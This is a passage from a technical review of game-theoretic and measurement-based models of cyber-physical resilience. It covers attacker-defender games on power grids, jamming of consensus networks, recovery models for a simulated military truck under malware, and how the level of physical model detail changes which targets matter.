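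In FlipIt, every attack succeeds instantly. In a variant called PLADD, for "probabilistic learning attacker, dynamic defender", attacks take a random time to succeed. The attacker also learns from success, so later attacks are faster. The defender can make a "take" move, such as changing a password, which regains control but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact. A "morph" move costs more but changes the system enough to make that knowledge useless.

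If the time to success has an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the defender resets the resource every τ days, an attacker who does not learn and starts again after every reset controls it for a fraction

1 − (μ/τ)(1 − e^(−τ/μ))

of the time. With a mean of 90 days and a reset every 90 days, this comes to 37%. Resetting every 30 days cuts it to 15%.

Chen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Propagation Modeling in Cyber Physical Systems*, proves that when an attacker needs several resources, a defender can reduce the attacker's chance of success just by shifting the reset dates. Suppose that the attacker needs two passwords, each of which takes 90 days on average to obtain and is reset every 90 days. If the defender changes both on the same day, the attacker holds both for 17% of the time on average. If the defender changes them 45 days apart, that falls to 12%, with no additional resets. When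 either password alone is enough, changing them on the same day is better, because the attacker then has access for 57% of the time, compared with 62% when the changes are staggered.

Chen models a whole attack by combining PLADD games with a Markov chain, in which moves between states are random rather than chosen by players. Chen uses the games for the attacker's preparation because it takes weeks or months and resets can undo it. The chain models the final actions, which take hours. In a four-substation grid, the attacker must hold three pieces of information about a substation before striking. Chen defines risk as the probability of a successful attack on a given day multiplied by the share of power lost, and estimates it by simulating 720 days.

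| Target | Probability of success | Share of power lost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation 1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Substation 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Substation 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Substation 4 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Substations 1 and 4 together | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Substation 4 has newer equipment that allows more frequent resets, which explains its low risk. But substations 1, 2 and 3 have identical settings, so their probabilities differ only by chance, as Chen acknowledges. One of the three pieces of information changes only every 360 days, so the simulation covered just two full cycles. If all the resets begin on the same day, the attacker holds all three pieces about 22% of the time on average at each of these three substations.

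The loss for substation 3 also looks too high. The substation uses two of the grid's three units of power, and the attack disconnects only those two. Correcting both figures gives substations 1 and 3 the same risk, about 0.15. An operator who relied on the published table would put substation 3 far ahead of the others without good reason.

In Chen's larger example, on the 39-junction grid, an attacker who waits until preparations for several substations are complete can do more damage but gets fewer opportunities. The probability of success is 27.5% for one substation, 21.0% for two and 14.7% for three, while the worst possible loss rises from 3,858 to 5,246 and 6,246 megawatts. The worst-case risk, which is the product of this probability and loss, is highest for two substations. For targets picked at random, the average risk is highest for three, because losing a single substation often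 disconnects no customers.

### Cutting and restoring links on a limited energy budget

Jamming a radio link uses energy, and so does overcoming the jamming with a stronger signal. Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus*, built a repeated game around these limits. In each round the attacker jams some links, and after a short delay the defender can restore some of them. When the jamming stops, all the links return to normal and a new round begins. By time t, a player may have used no more than

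κ + ρt

units of energy, where κ is the initial supply and ρ is the rate at which it recharges.

The players compete over a measure of connectivity. For a connected network, this is the number of links the attacker would have to cut to split it. For a split network, it is minus the number of links needed to rejoin it. The attacker gains at most one point per jammed link, so jamming is never worthwhile if it costs more than 1 per link per unit of time. The defender's threshold is 2, because restoring the last missing link changes the measure from −1 to +1.

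To connect the game with a physical process, Nugraha and colleagues consider a group of agents that must agree on a common value. Each agent keeps adjusting its value towards those of its neighbours, as vehicles might do to settle on a shared speed. In a network of four agents and five links, the agents reach rough agreement in 1.04 time units without jamming. With jamming, they take 1.54 if the attacker starts with an energy supply of 0.5, and about 4 if it starts with 5 and recharges slightly faster.

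The energy formula helps explain the difference. In the first round, the weaker attacker can jam all five links for 0.31 time units, but the defender cannot respond until 0.3 have passed, so there is almost nothing to restore. The stronger attacker can keep jamming for 3.1 time units, while the defender's energy lasts only about 0.6 when restoring the three links that reconnect the network.

A denser network helps even when the defender does nothing. If every agent is linked to every other, the attacker has to jam more links to split the network and runs out of energy sooner. Nugraha and colleagues found that in such a network the attacker stops as soon as the defender is able to respond, and the agents reach agreement faster than in a simple chain.

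Unlike the players in Shapley's games, these players plan only for the current round. An attacker may therefore spend energy that would do more harm later, and a defender may save too little for a worse attack. The players also ignore how close the agents are to agreement, although jamming does little harm once the agents' values are nearly equal.

### Resilience as a limit on loss

Farooq and Zhu use stochastic games to define resilience itself. A system is resilient if

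v(s) ≤ L̄ for every state s

where v(s) is the future loss when both players follow equilibrium strategies and L̄ is the largest loss that the operator is willing to accept. The resilience index of the first section describes one trajectory after one attack. This definition covers an attacker who adapts to the defence and keeps attacking, and it applies to a system that is already damaged as well as to a healthy one.

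Their example is a mobile phone network that runs a service on one of several local computers. An attacker can flood that computer with false requests, and the defender can move the service, give it more capacity or spread the work. The waiting requests x follow

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (genuine requests) + (false requests) − (requests served)

Suppose 100 genuine and 60 false requests arrive in each step and the computer can serve 120. The queue grows by 40 per step. If the defender raises the capacity to 180, the queue shrinks by 20 per step, and a backlog of 200 clears in ten steps. Moving the service also interrupts it, so Farooq and Zhu suggest that a good policy might move it only when the queue exceeds some critical length.

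In the three-state grid, suppose the operator sets L̄ at 40 hours. With ordinary repair the grid fails the test, because the future loss from the degraded state is 53.5 hours. Halving the intrusions lowers that loss to 46.9 hours, which is still too high, but faster repair lowers it to 34.4 hours and the grid passes. Only faster repair meets the definition, although halving intrusions gave a lower loss from the normal state than faster repair did.

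The result depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the loss from the degraded state is 54.7 hours even with faster repair, so the grid fails to meet the limit. A limit therefore means little without a discount factor, just as a resilience index means little without the period it covers. Like the index, v(s) reflects only the total loss, so an operator who cares about the depth of an outage needs a separate limit on depth.

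## Measuring trajectories first and fitting simple models to them

Most of the numbers in the games described so far are assumptions. Zhu and Başar chose failure rates of 0.1 and 0.95 for their generator, and Guo and colleagues assumed that defending a pair of nodes halves the attacker's chance of success. If these inputs are wrong, even an exact solution to the game is bad advice. Kott and Linkov (2021) argue for measurement instead in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*. In this approach, researchers should attack a system many times under controlled conditions, record how its performance falls and recovers, and fit the simplest equation that reproduces the curves.

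A model with two parameters needs far less data than even a small stochastic game, and it is easier to prove wrong. A stochastic game with three states and two actions for each player has 12 combinations of state and actions. Each combination needs two probabilities (the third follows from them), so there are 24 to estimate. Estimating just one probability of about 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 225 trials. Researchers can fit the two-parameter model to one batch of runs and see whether it predicts the next. If they guess the inputs instead, they have no data to check them against.

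### The truck experiments

The main example is a military-vehicle project linked to the US Army Research Laboratory, where Kott was chief scientist. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a test bed in which a simulated truck drives a route while malware attacks its Controller Area Network, the internal network that connects a vehicle's electronic units. The researchers use the term "bonware" for whatever counters the malware, including an autonomous cyber-defence program and any physical features that help the truck resist or recover. For instance, a heavy truck's momentum could carry it through a brief loss of power.

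The experiments are systematic and repeatable, so researchers can send the truck along the same route under the same attack many times. Repetition separates the effect of the attack from luck. If single runs typically differ from their average by 10 percentage points, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

Doing large numbers of runs is practical only if each one takes few resources. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (2023) argues that a reasonable approximation of a generic vehicle is enough, for now, for research on how to measure resilience. That is fair for testing a method of measurement, but the fitted numbers describe a simulated truck, and tests on an actual vehicle were still to come.

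### Damage and recovery in one equation

The fitted model follows the truck's functionality F, meaning how well it is performing at a given moment as a share of normal:

dF/dt = B(1 − F) − MF

The term MF is the damage. M is the strength of the malware, and the damage is proportional to the functionality that remains, so a truck that is barely working has little left to lose. The term B(1 − F) is the recovery. B is the strength of the bonware, and recovery is fastest when the truck is furthest below normal. If M and B stay constant, functionality approaches the level at which the two terms balance:

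F* = B/(M + B)
F(t) = F* + (F₀ − F*)e^(−(M+B)t)

where F₀ is the functionality at the start.

A researcher can read both M and B off a graph of functionality over time. The curve flattens at B/(M + B) and approaches that level at rate M + B. Suppose functionality settles at 60% and covers 63% of the distance to that level in 2 minutes. Then M + B = 0.5 per minute, so B = 0.3 and M = 0.2.

The equation produces a whole trajectory, as in this invented attack. The malware has M = 0.2 per minute, and the bonware has B = 0.3 but takes 5 minutes to start.

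- For the first 5 minutes only the malware is active, and functionality falls to e^(−0.2 × 5) = 0.37.
- For the next 4 minutes both are active. Functionality rises towards 0.6 and reaches 0.6 − 0.23e^(−0.5 × 4) = 0.57.
- The defence program then removes the malware, so M = 0. Functionality follows 1 − 0.43e^(−0.3t) and passes 95% after another 7.2 minutes, about 16 minutes after the attack began.

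Over 20 minutes, the resilience index is 0.74. Doubling B raises it to 0.81. Halving the delay before the bonware starts, with the malware still removed 4 minutes later, raises it to 0.83.

The equation is simple, so it can only describe functionality that changes smoothly and never quite reaches zero. This suits a truck that slows down better than a breaker that instantly cuts power to a town. If the malware starts at different times in different runs, the average curve falls more gently than the curve for any single run, and a fit to it would make the malware look weaker than it is. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023), from the same project, deals with this by extending the model to a stochastic differential equation in which the times when malware and bonware are active are random.

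### A deadline for finding the intruder

Another way to make fewer guesses is to ask only whether the physical process could survive the worst an attacker might do in a given time. Clark and Zonouz, in *Cyber-Physical Resilience*, call a system resilient if it can return to normal after any attack that operators detect and remove within a time T. To check this, they need a model of the plant, a list of the controllers the attacker has taken over, and T, but not the attacker's goals or the likelihood of an attack.

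Their simplest example has one physical variable and two controllers of limited strength:

dx/dt = ax + u₁ + u₂

Here x is the deviation from normal, and neither controller can push harder than m. Because a is positive, deviations grow when nobody intervenes. The attacker takes over the second controller and pushes outwards with full strength. The first controller can at best cancel this push, so the deviation grows as e^(at). Once the operators have disconnected the second controller, the first can bring the plant back only if the deviation is still below m/a, because m must be greater than ax.

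In an invented example, a = 0.1 per second, m = 1 and the deviation is 2 when the attack starts. The point of no return is a deviation of 10, which the plant reaches after 10 × ln 5 = 16.1 seconds.

| Operators remove the intruder after | Deviation at that time | Further time to return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.3 | 4 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 9.0 | 23 seconds |
| 17 seconds | 10.9 | Never |

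Delay has little effect at first, but the effect then rises steeply, which a model with a fixed repair time would leave out. Under the formula, doubling the strength of both controllers moves the deadline from 16 to 23 seconds, while halving a, so that deviations grow half as fast, moves it to 46 seconds.

Clark and Zonouz also define a cost of recovery, which has no physical unit. It adds up the squared deviations and squared control effort on the way back to normal, starting from the worst state the attacker can reach. They calculated it for a standard test grid with 57 junctions, 80 lines and seven generators. They first raised demand by 10% to make the grid less stable, because a stable linear system returns to normal by itself and so passes the test trivially.

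| Generators whose controllers are compromised | Cost of recovery (×10⁷) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 14.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 7.99 |
| 5 and 7 | 1,350 |
| 4 and 7 | Recovery impossible |

The grid can recover from the loss of any single controller, but not from the loss of three of the 21 possible pairs. Losing generator 7 has the lowest cost of any single loss, yet generator 7 belongs to one of those three pairs, so a ranking of single generators would be a poor guide to what needs protection. Recovery also depends on the grid's topology. Removing one line often sharply raised the worst cost of losing a single controller and in some cases made recovery impossible, while doubling the demand at one junction hardly changed that cost.

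However, one of these figures must be wrong. Clark and Zonouz write that the cost always rises as the attacker takes over more controllers, but the figure for losing generators 3 and 4 together is lower than the figure for losing 4 alone. Their statement is more believable than the figures, because an operator who still has generator 3 could choose not to use it.

The deadline also does not affect whether this grid can recover. The calculation puts no limit on the strength of the controllers, and a controller of unlimited strength can correct any deviation it can influence at all. The fatal pairs are fatal because the remaining controllers cannot influence some unstable movement of the grid, and finding the intruder sooner would not change that. Calculating how many seconds a grid operator has would require the version with limited controllers, which Clark and Zonouz develop in theory but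 do not apply to the grid.

They assume, too, that operators discover every attack from its traces in the computers, and leave detection from the plant's behaviour to later work.

### A robot that decides whether to continue

That metric takes T as an input, and somebody still has to respond within that time. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, built a program that decides how to respond while the system is running. Their "resilience manager" monitors a simulated service robot with wheels, two arms and grippers as it drives to a target or carries a bottle to a table. At each step it checks that the attacker has not compromised any device the current task requires, and that a performance score is above a threshold. If either check fails, it searches for a set of compromised devices that it can neutralise so that both checks pass again. If there is none, the robot stops.

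The performance score is

ψ = e^(−(α₁k₁ + α₂k₂))

where k₁ is the number of compromised devices that the task requires, k₂ is the number of other compromised devices, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. In the most severe test, the attacker slows the left wheels, which the robot needs, and then the left arm, which it doesn't. With weights of 0.15 and 0.20, the score falls to e^(−0.35) = 0.70, below the threshold of 0.8 that applies when a required device is compromised. The manager neutralises the attack on the wheels. Only the arm is then compromised, the score rises to e^(−0.20) = 0.82, and the threshold drops to 0.72. The robot completes its task 1.8 seconds late, with a reported degradation of 9%. In the same attack without a remedy, the robot halts.

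(The published list of settings gives the second weight as 0.04 for this run. The score would then have been 0.83 and the second check would have passed, so 0.20 is evidently the value that produced the result.)

The 1.8 seconds was measured in the simulation, but the score depends on a formula and weights that Imrell and colleagues chose, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the robot was working at 70% of its normal speed. The 9% is also hard to interpret. They define degradation relative to the task's normal duration, and 1.8 seconds is 9% of 20 seconds. But the robot in the run without a remedy halted 27 seconds before its normal finishing time, so the normal duration of that run must have been longer than 20 seconds.

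The study shows that the software follows its own rules in most of the eight scenarios. One exception is a run in which the attacker strikes four times and the manager restores the robot each time. The robot finished according to the text but halted according to the summary table. The study is a much weaker measurement of resilience than the truck experiments. It reports no repeated runs, every detection is correct, and every attempt to neutralise an attack works. Imrell and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and recommend several runs per scenario, with averages and standard deviations.

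### What happens when the attacker changes

A fitted curve describes the attacker in the experiment. If the trucks' owner installs a better defence because of the results, a real attacker may switch to different malware, for which nobody has measured M and B. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* acknowledges that resilience depends on the attack, but its experiments do not include an adversary who switches repeatedly. A fitted equilibrium therefore applies only to one combination of truck, defence and attack. More runs of the same kind would make the figure more precise but would not extend it to other combinations.

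The natural reply is to measure several attacks against several defences and analyse the results as a game. Suppose researchers test two defence programs against two kinds of malware and fit M and B for each pair. The table gives invented rates per minute and the resulting equilibrium.

| | Malware 1 | Malware 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | M = 0.1, B = 0.9: 90% | M = 0.3, B = 0.3: 50% |
| Defence B | M = 0.2, B = 0.3: 60% | M = 0.1, B = 0.4: 80% |

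A team that tested only malware 1 would install defence A on every truck and expect 90% of normal functionality. An attacker who learned of this would use malware 2 and reduce functionality to 50%. If the owner instead installs A on a third of the trucks and B on the rest, and the attacker cannot tell which truck has which, average functionality is 70% whichever malware the attacker chooses. This 70% is the value of the game. All the functionality figures come from fitted curves.

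The experiments for such a small table would be practical. At 30 runs per pair, for example, four pairs take 120 runs. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten kinds of malware and ten defences make 100 pairs and 3,000 runs, before anyone varies the truck or the terrain. The game also covers only malware that somebody has thought to test, so it leaves out anything new that an attacker invents.

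In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, the truck researchers ask whether game theory could help to formulate their models and metrics. Clark and Zonouz go further by using a physical measure of recovery in a game, but they calculate it from a model of the plant rather than fitting it to experiments. Each cyber state in their game is a set of compromised computers, and its payoff is the cost of recovering from the loss of the controllers in that set. The operator and the attacker take turns, as in the response engine of Zonouz and colleagues, and value iteration gives each state a score that reflects how much damage the attacker could do from there and how many steps away that damage is.

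They tried the game on a simulated control network based on a real one, with 59 computers and firewalls and about 100 firewall rules, and assumed that every computer was vulnerable. The game ranks the attacker's possible moves, and the top-ranked move is the first step on the shortest route to the worst physical damage. In the printed equations, the operator maximises a payoff that is really a cost, so the scores make sense only as measures of danger. The payoffs came from a power-flow simulation of a different grid, and the game did not use the recovery costs of the 57-junction grid, including its three fatal pairs.

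## How much physical detail changes the answer

The payoffs in these games come from a model of the physical process, which can be anything from a map of connections to a simulation of every generator's motion. A cruder model may give the wrong size for the losses, the wrong ranking of the targets, or both. For example, a model might predict losses of 10, 8 and 5 hours for attacks on three substations. If the true losses are 20, 16 and 10, the operator may spend too little on protection but will still protect the right substation. If they are 20, 16 and 30, the attacker will choose the third substation, which the operator thought mattered least.

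### From a map to a simulation

Most of the evidence concerns power grids, for which modellers have five main choices. The table lists them from the least computationally demanding to the most.

| Model | What it calculates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Which junctions still have a path to a generator | Capacities and the laws of electricity |
| Maximum flow | The most power the lines could carry to customers | How power divides between routes |
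| Linearised power flow | The power on each line | Energy losses and changes in voltage |
| Full alternating-current (AC) power flow | Voltages, losses and the power on each line | The transition from one steady state to the next |
| Transient dynamics with protection relays | Motion from moment to moment, and the automatic disconnection of equipment | Usually the operators and their computers |

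Engineers call the linearised version "DC power flow", although the current in the grid is alternating.

A small invented grid shows what the third model adds to the second. A generator supplies a town through a direct line that can carry 50 MW and a detour of two lines that can carry 100 MW each. In a maximum-flow model, the grid can deliver 150 MW, so it meets a demand of 90 MW. But the three lines are electrically identical, so the detour has twice the resistance of the direct line, and two-thirds of the power takes the direct line. That line reaches its limit when the total is 75 MW, leaving 15 MW of demand unserved. Cutting the direct line would let the detour carry all 90 MW, whereas in a maximum-flow model, losing a line never increases the power delivered.

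### When a map of connections is enough

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared two measures based on a grid's map with the size of the simulated blackout. They used 40 regional grids from the eastern US power system, with 336 to 1,473 junctions each, and a standard test grid with 300. They removed up to ten junctions from each grid, either at random or by picking those with the most connections, the most power passing through, the least power passing through, or the highest "betweenness" (the number of shortest paths that run through a junction).

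The two map measures were connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a junction can no longer reach, and the average distance between junctions. The simulation calculated linearised flows, disconnected any line that stayed heavily overloaded for a few seconds, and recalculated the flows until no more lines failed.

Choosing junctions by betweenness did the most damage as measured by distance, choosing them by number of connections caused the most connectivity loss, and choosing them by amount of power caused the largest blackouts. Removing the ten busiest junctions blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random junctions and 5% for the ten least busy. An earlier topological study, which attracted attention from the government and the press, had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded junctions could cause disproportionately large failures. Hines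 and colleagues measured load differently, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but in their simulation a defender who acted on that conclusion would have protected the junctions whose removal caused the smallest blackouts.

Across all simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for only about 23% of the variation in blackout size. Many attacks with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. For attacks chosen by betweenness, the correlation was 0.138.

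Hines and colleagues recommend defending the substations with the most power, connections and betweenness. However, they tested attacks that followed simple rules, not the worst attacks an optimiser could find. Alderson and colleagues warn that even in a plain maximum-flow network, the most important component is not necessarily the one with the greatest capacity or the most flow.

Models that use only a map of the grid do better when the grid has plenty of spare capacity or when the damage is very large. *Comparisons of purely topological model, betweenness based model* (Ouyang, 2013) compared a topological model, a model that uses betweenness as a substitute for load, and a linearised flow model on the 300-junction grid. When every line could carry at least 1.36 times its normal load, rerouted power rarely overloaded anything, so any two of the models gave the same loss of flow for more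 than 85% of single-junction failures.

In *Comparisons of complex network based models and direct current power flow model*, Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2014) found that, for deliberate attacks, the topological model matched the linearised flow model once attack intensity exceeded 0.147. The more elaborate betweenness model matched it only above 0.73. If intensity is the share of junctions removed, these thresholds are about 44 and 219 of 300 junctions. Attackers in this report's staged models typically hit fewer than ten components, which is well within the range where the choice of model matters.

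In *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) tested how well nine measures that are simpler to compute could predict the lost load given by a full AC flow model. They removed junctions or lines from a 24-junction grid, in 1,000 random orders each. Measures that included more physical detail were generally more accurate. One of the better ones was a simple capacity model, which sends each generator's output through the network until that output is used up and ignores how power divides between routes. It did well when junctions failed but less well when lines failed, because it doesn't limit what a line can carry.

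Several measures were roughly right about the average loss but far off in individual cases. An attacker chooses specific cases, so accuracy on average is of little help in a game. The measures closest to the reference, including linearised flow, also nearly always understated the loss. The simplest measures took 0.1 seconds per scenario. Linearised flow took 1.2 seconds for junction failures and 3.8 for line failures, while full AC flow took 3.5 and 10.8 seconds respectively.

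### Linearised or full power flow

Most attacker-defender models of grids use linearised power flow, mainly because duality, which merges the attacker's problem with the operator's, works neatly for linear equations but not for the nonlinear full AC equations. *The N-K Problem in Power Grids* (2009) calls the choice "thorny", since the linear version is only an approximation but the full one can be intractable. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024) argues that the linear version is often sufficient for transmission grids, which carry power over long distances at high voltage. *The Impact of the Topology on Cascading Failures in Electric Power Grids* (2014) quotes an average error of up to 5% in line flows for the linear version, with calculations that run 7 to 10 times faster.

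An error of 5% is usually harmless for a single failure. *Comparing the Effects of Failures in Power Grids* (Cetinay, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) tested the two models on three test grids and the Polish transmission grid, which has 3,120 junctions. The study calculated how the loss of one line changed the flows on the others, as a proportion of the original flow. The two models' results were within 0.05 of each other in about 80% of cases on the smallest grid and 98% on the Polish one.

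Cascades magnify the small differences between the full AC and linearised models. If a line's limit is 100 MW and the two models give flows of 99 and 101 MW, the line stays in service in one model and fails in the other, so later flows are calculated on different grids. In one cascade on a 118-junction grid, two lines overloaded at the first stage in the AC model but not in the linearised one. By the end, the grid was still serving 38% of demand in the AC model and 58% in the linearised one. On the Polish grid, the share of demand served differed between the models by more than 40 percentage points in 60% of the cascades that began with two line failures. The linearised model usually gave the higher share.

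The targets also changed. On the two larger grids, the AC and linearised flow models produced similar numbers of failed lines, but the lines that overloaded most often were very different. A planner who checked only the number of failures would have missed this difference.

Full AC flow is also an imperfect reference, because its equations sometimes have no solution for a damaged grid, or the solver cannot find one. Cetinay and colleagues treat both cases as a sign that the grid cannot operate, and cut demand until the solver finds a solution. Some of the extra loss in the AC model may therefore come from this rule. They also found that the gap between the models depends on how the simulation rebalances supply and demand. AC models don't always predict more damage. In *Towards Statistical Methods for Minimizing Effects of Failure Cascades* (2022), they generally led to more failed lines and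 lost load, but at normal demand they produced no cascades, while the linearised model produced a few.

### Damage before the operator can respond

*Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* (2017) points out that some attack models count only long-term losses and ignore the cascade immediately after the attack. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission on 18 test grids with 14 to 4,661 junctions.

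The model includes an automatic response between the attack and the operator's decision. The attacker cuts k lines, which may split the grid into pieces. The generators in each piece adjust their output to match demand, power redistributes, and every line above its limit disconnects. Only then can the operator change the generators' output and cut off demand, with both the attacked and the overloaded lines out of service. The table compares the worst attacks found with and without the automatic response, for attacks on one to eight lines.

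| | Normal demand | Heavy demand |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in lost load | 60.8% | 135.6% |
| Increase when the attacker cuts one line | 161.5% | 423.3% |
| Increase when the attacker cuts eight lines | 24.6% | 54.6% |
| Share of the standard model's targets that the fuller model also attacks | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| Cases with no target in common | 22% | 17% |
| Cases with identical targets | 19% | 10% |

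The gap between the two models is widest for small attacks, which need the fewest resources. When three lines were cut on a 240-junction grid, the two models' attacks shared two of the three lines. The standard model's attack caused a loss of 14.5% of demand, and the other model's attack caused a loss of 25.1%.

A planner with only the standard model could partly correct its loss estimates by assuming a stronger attacker, but this would not correct its choice of targets. The attacker in the standard model needed an average of 1.2 more lines to cause the same loss at normal demand and 2.6 more at heavy demand.

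However, a defence chosen with the standard model can still work well when the fuller model's worst attack has different targets. Suppose the worst attack is on lines A and B in the standard model, but on C and D in the fuller model, where it causes a loss of 1,000 MW. If attacking A and B causes a loss of 950 MW in the fuller model, a defender who protects A and B instead of C and D adds at most 50 MW to the loss. If it causes a loss of 400 MW, and no other attack is worse once C and D are protected, the mistake adds 600 MW. Telling these cases apart requires testing the standard model's best defence against the worst attack in the fuller model. Chio and colleagues compare only attacks, so their results show that the targets change but not how much money a defender would waste.

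Their automatic response is also simple. It disconnects overloaded lines once, without checking whether the rerouted power overloads others. When they replaced it with a simulator of generator dynamics on the 240-junction grid, the loss rose by another 13%, both for attacks on one line and for attacks on two. This suggests that adding a crude overload rule captures more of the missing damage than moving from that rule to full dynamics, but one grid and two sizes of attack are weak evidence for a general rule. The simulator also could not handle attacks that split the grid.

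Some failures appear only in a dynamic model. If generators lose step with one another, protection equipment disconnects them, and the grid can collapse even though a workable steady state exists in theory. In *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), a linearised steady-state analysis of attacks on highly connected junctions understated the number of junctions lost and missed a collapse of this kind.

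### How cascades change the equilibrium

A cascade changes the attacker's best target, and therefore where the defender should spend. Wu, Guo and colleagues study this in *Attack-defense game modeling framework from a vulnerability perspective*, using a Stackelberg game on a 57-junction grid. The defender divides a budget among five critical junctions, and the attacker sees the division before dividing its own. An attack on a junction succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*), where *a* is the attacker's spending there and *d* is the defender's. When a junction fails, its lines fail too. Power is then redistributed according to a linearised flow model, and lines above their capacity fail until the grid is stable.

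Wu and colleagues made one list of critical junctions from static features (connections, betweenness and normal power), which contained junctions 1, 8, 9, 13 and 15. They made other lists by removing each junction in turn and simulating the resulting cascade at different line capacities.

| Line capacity as a multiple of normal flow | Five most critical junctions with cascades | Number also on the static list |
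|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2, 3, 8, 15, 17 | 2 |
| 1.3 | 3, 7, 8, 14, 17 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2, 8, 14, 15, 16 | 2 |
| 1.7 | 1, 8, 15, 16, 17 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 1, 8, 9, 15, 17 | 4 |

As in Ouyang's comparison, the method that needs less computation works best when the lines have plenty of spare capacity. When they have little, it misses junctions such as 14, which has few connections and carries little power but causes more damage than junction 15 when it fails.

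The success formula shows how much such an omission could help an attacker. At a capacity of 1.5, the defender spends 13.2% of its budget on junction 14 and an attacker with the same budget spends 15.3%, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.153/(0.153 + 0.132) = 0.54. A defender using the static list would spend nothing there, and any attack on the junction would succeed. Wu and colleagues do not test this case because both players in their comparison use the same list, so an attacker never gets to exploit a junction that the defender has overlooked.

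The exact budget shares are less reliable than the lists of critical junctions. At capacities of 1.9 and 2.0, the critical junctions are the same and the payoffs are almost identical, but the share of the attacker's budget spent on junction 8 rises from 4% to 31%. Either many strategies are nearly as good as one another, or the heuristic solver had not converged on the best one.

*Robustness Analysis of Multilayer Infrastructure Networks Based on Incomplete Information Stackelberg Game* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) finds that cascades can reverse the defender's preference. The network has two linked layers of 500 nodes each, and the defender hides some links to mislead the attacker. Each player can start with either the best-connected or the least-connected nodes, and well-connected nodes take more resources to attack or defend. Without cascades, the defender typically protects the best-connected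 nodes with a probability above 0.7. With cascades, a defender with fewer resources than the attacker usually switches entirely to the least-connected nodes. The attacker can remove many of these with the resources needed to remove one well-connected node, and the load they shed is enough to bring down the rest. A defender with more resources than the attacker generally chooses each option half the time.

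Cascades also reduced the value of deception. Without cascades, hiding links raised the defender's payoff by an average of 7.6% or 10.5%, depending on how strongly cost rose with connections. With cascades, hiding links made little difference because the outcome depended mainly on which side had more resources.

This reversal may not apply to a power grid. In the model by Li and colleagues, a failed node passes its load to its neighbours. Hines and colleagues criticise the use of this rule for electricity because, after a failure, current may reroute through distant lines and leave a neighbour carrying less than before. In their simulation, attacking the ten least busy nodes caused the smallest blackouts. Prices explain part of the disagreement, because Hines and colleagues compared attacks on equal numbers of nodes, while Li and colleagues compared attacks with equal budgets.

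### When the two time scales can be separated

A rough test of time-scale separation is the probability that the cyber state changes again before the physical process settles. For a constant transition rate λ and a settling time T, this probability is 1 − e^(−λT).

If successful intrusions occur once every ten days on average and a generator settles in ten seconds, the probability of a second intrusion before the generator settles is about 1 in 86,000. A model with one fixed loss per attack is then an excellent approximation. But if restoration takes six hours and an intruder who is already inside acts once every ten hours on average, the probability of a second attack before restoration ends is 45%, and the model would omit that attack.

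The hybrid game is also less useful when the time scales are truly separate. In the earlier example of a one-variable plant, a transition rate of 0.5 made the controller act about a quarter more strongly before any attack. If that rate is per day and the plant moves in seconds, the increase is about four parts in a million. The controller can then ignore the attacker, and a stochastic game with fixed payoffs gives practically the same answer with much less work. The full coupling matters most when the time scales overlap, but the simplification that makes the hybrid game manageable fails in that case.

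A model may need physical detail even when the physics is fast, because an attacker may choose when to strike. Suppose that a grid settles within seconds of an attack but is under strain for two hours a day, when an attack would cut off 40% of demand. The same attack at any other time would cut off 5%. An attack at a random moment would cut off (2 × 40 + 22 × 5)/24 = 7.9% on average, but an attacker who can read the sensors would wait for the strain and cut off 40%. Splitting each cyber state into "strained" and "normal" would fix this example but double the number of states. Attacks timed to follow an earlier failure, like those that Hasan and colleagues studied, are harder to include because the number of possible sequences grows quickly.

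The results of Chio and colleagues also show that time-scale separation justifies ignoring how long the transition takes, but not the damage that occurs during it. Relays can disconnect lines within seconds, and the grid then settles into a worse state than a steady-state calculation predicts. A modeller can keep the separation and still get the right payoff if each payoff calculation includes those failures.

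### The cost of simulating both sides

The most detailed option is co-simulation, which runs a simulator of the physical process alongside a simulator of the computers and network. The two programs exchange measurements and commands, so a delayed message can change the voltage and a change in voltage can trigger an alarm. This captures interactions that a table of payoffs leaves out, but each run gives the result of only one sequence of actions, and a game requires the results of many.

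Simulating the electrical side alone takes a lot of computing time. For attacks on one line of the 240-junction grid, Chio and colleagues needed 107 seconds with the dynamic simulator and 3 seconds with their simple overload rule. For two lines, they needed 1.8 hours and 4 minutes. The overload rule only roughly doubled the standard model's running time for one line and added a third for eight. Building the rule into the operator's equations, instead of running it separately, took about eight to twelve times as long and failed to solve grids with more than 300 junctions within the half-hour limit.

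The one-line search with the simulator took about three seconds per round. The grid has 448 lines, so there are 14.9 million possible three-line attacks, and simulating them one after another would take about a year and a half. If the cyber side involves chance, each attack also needs repeated runs, and 100 runs per attack would take about 150 years.

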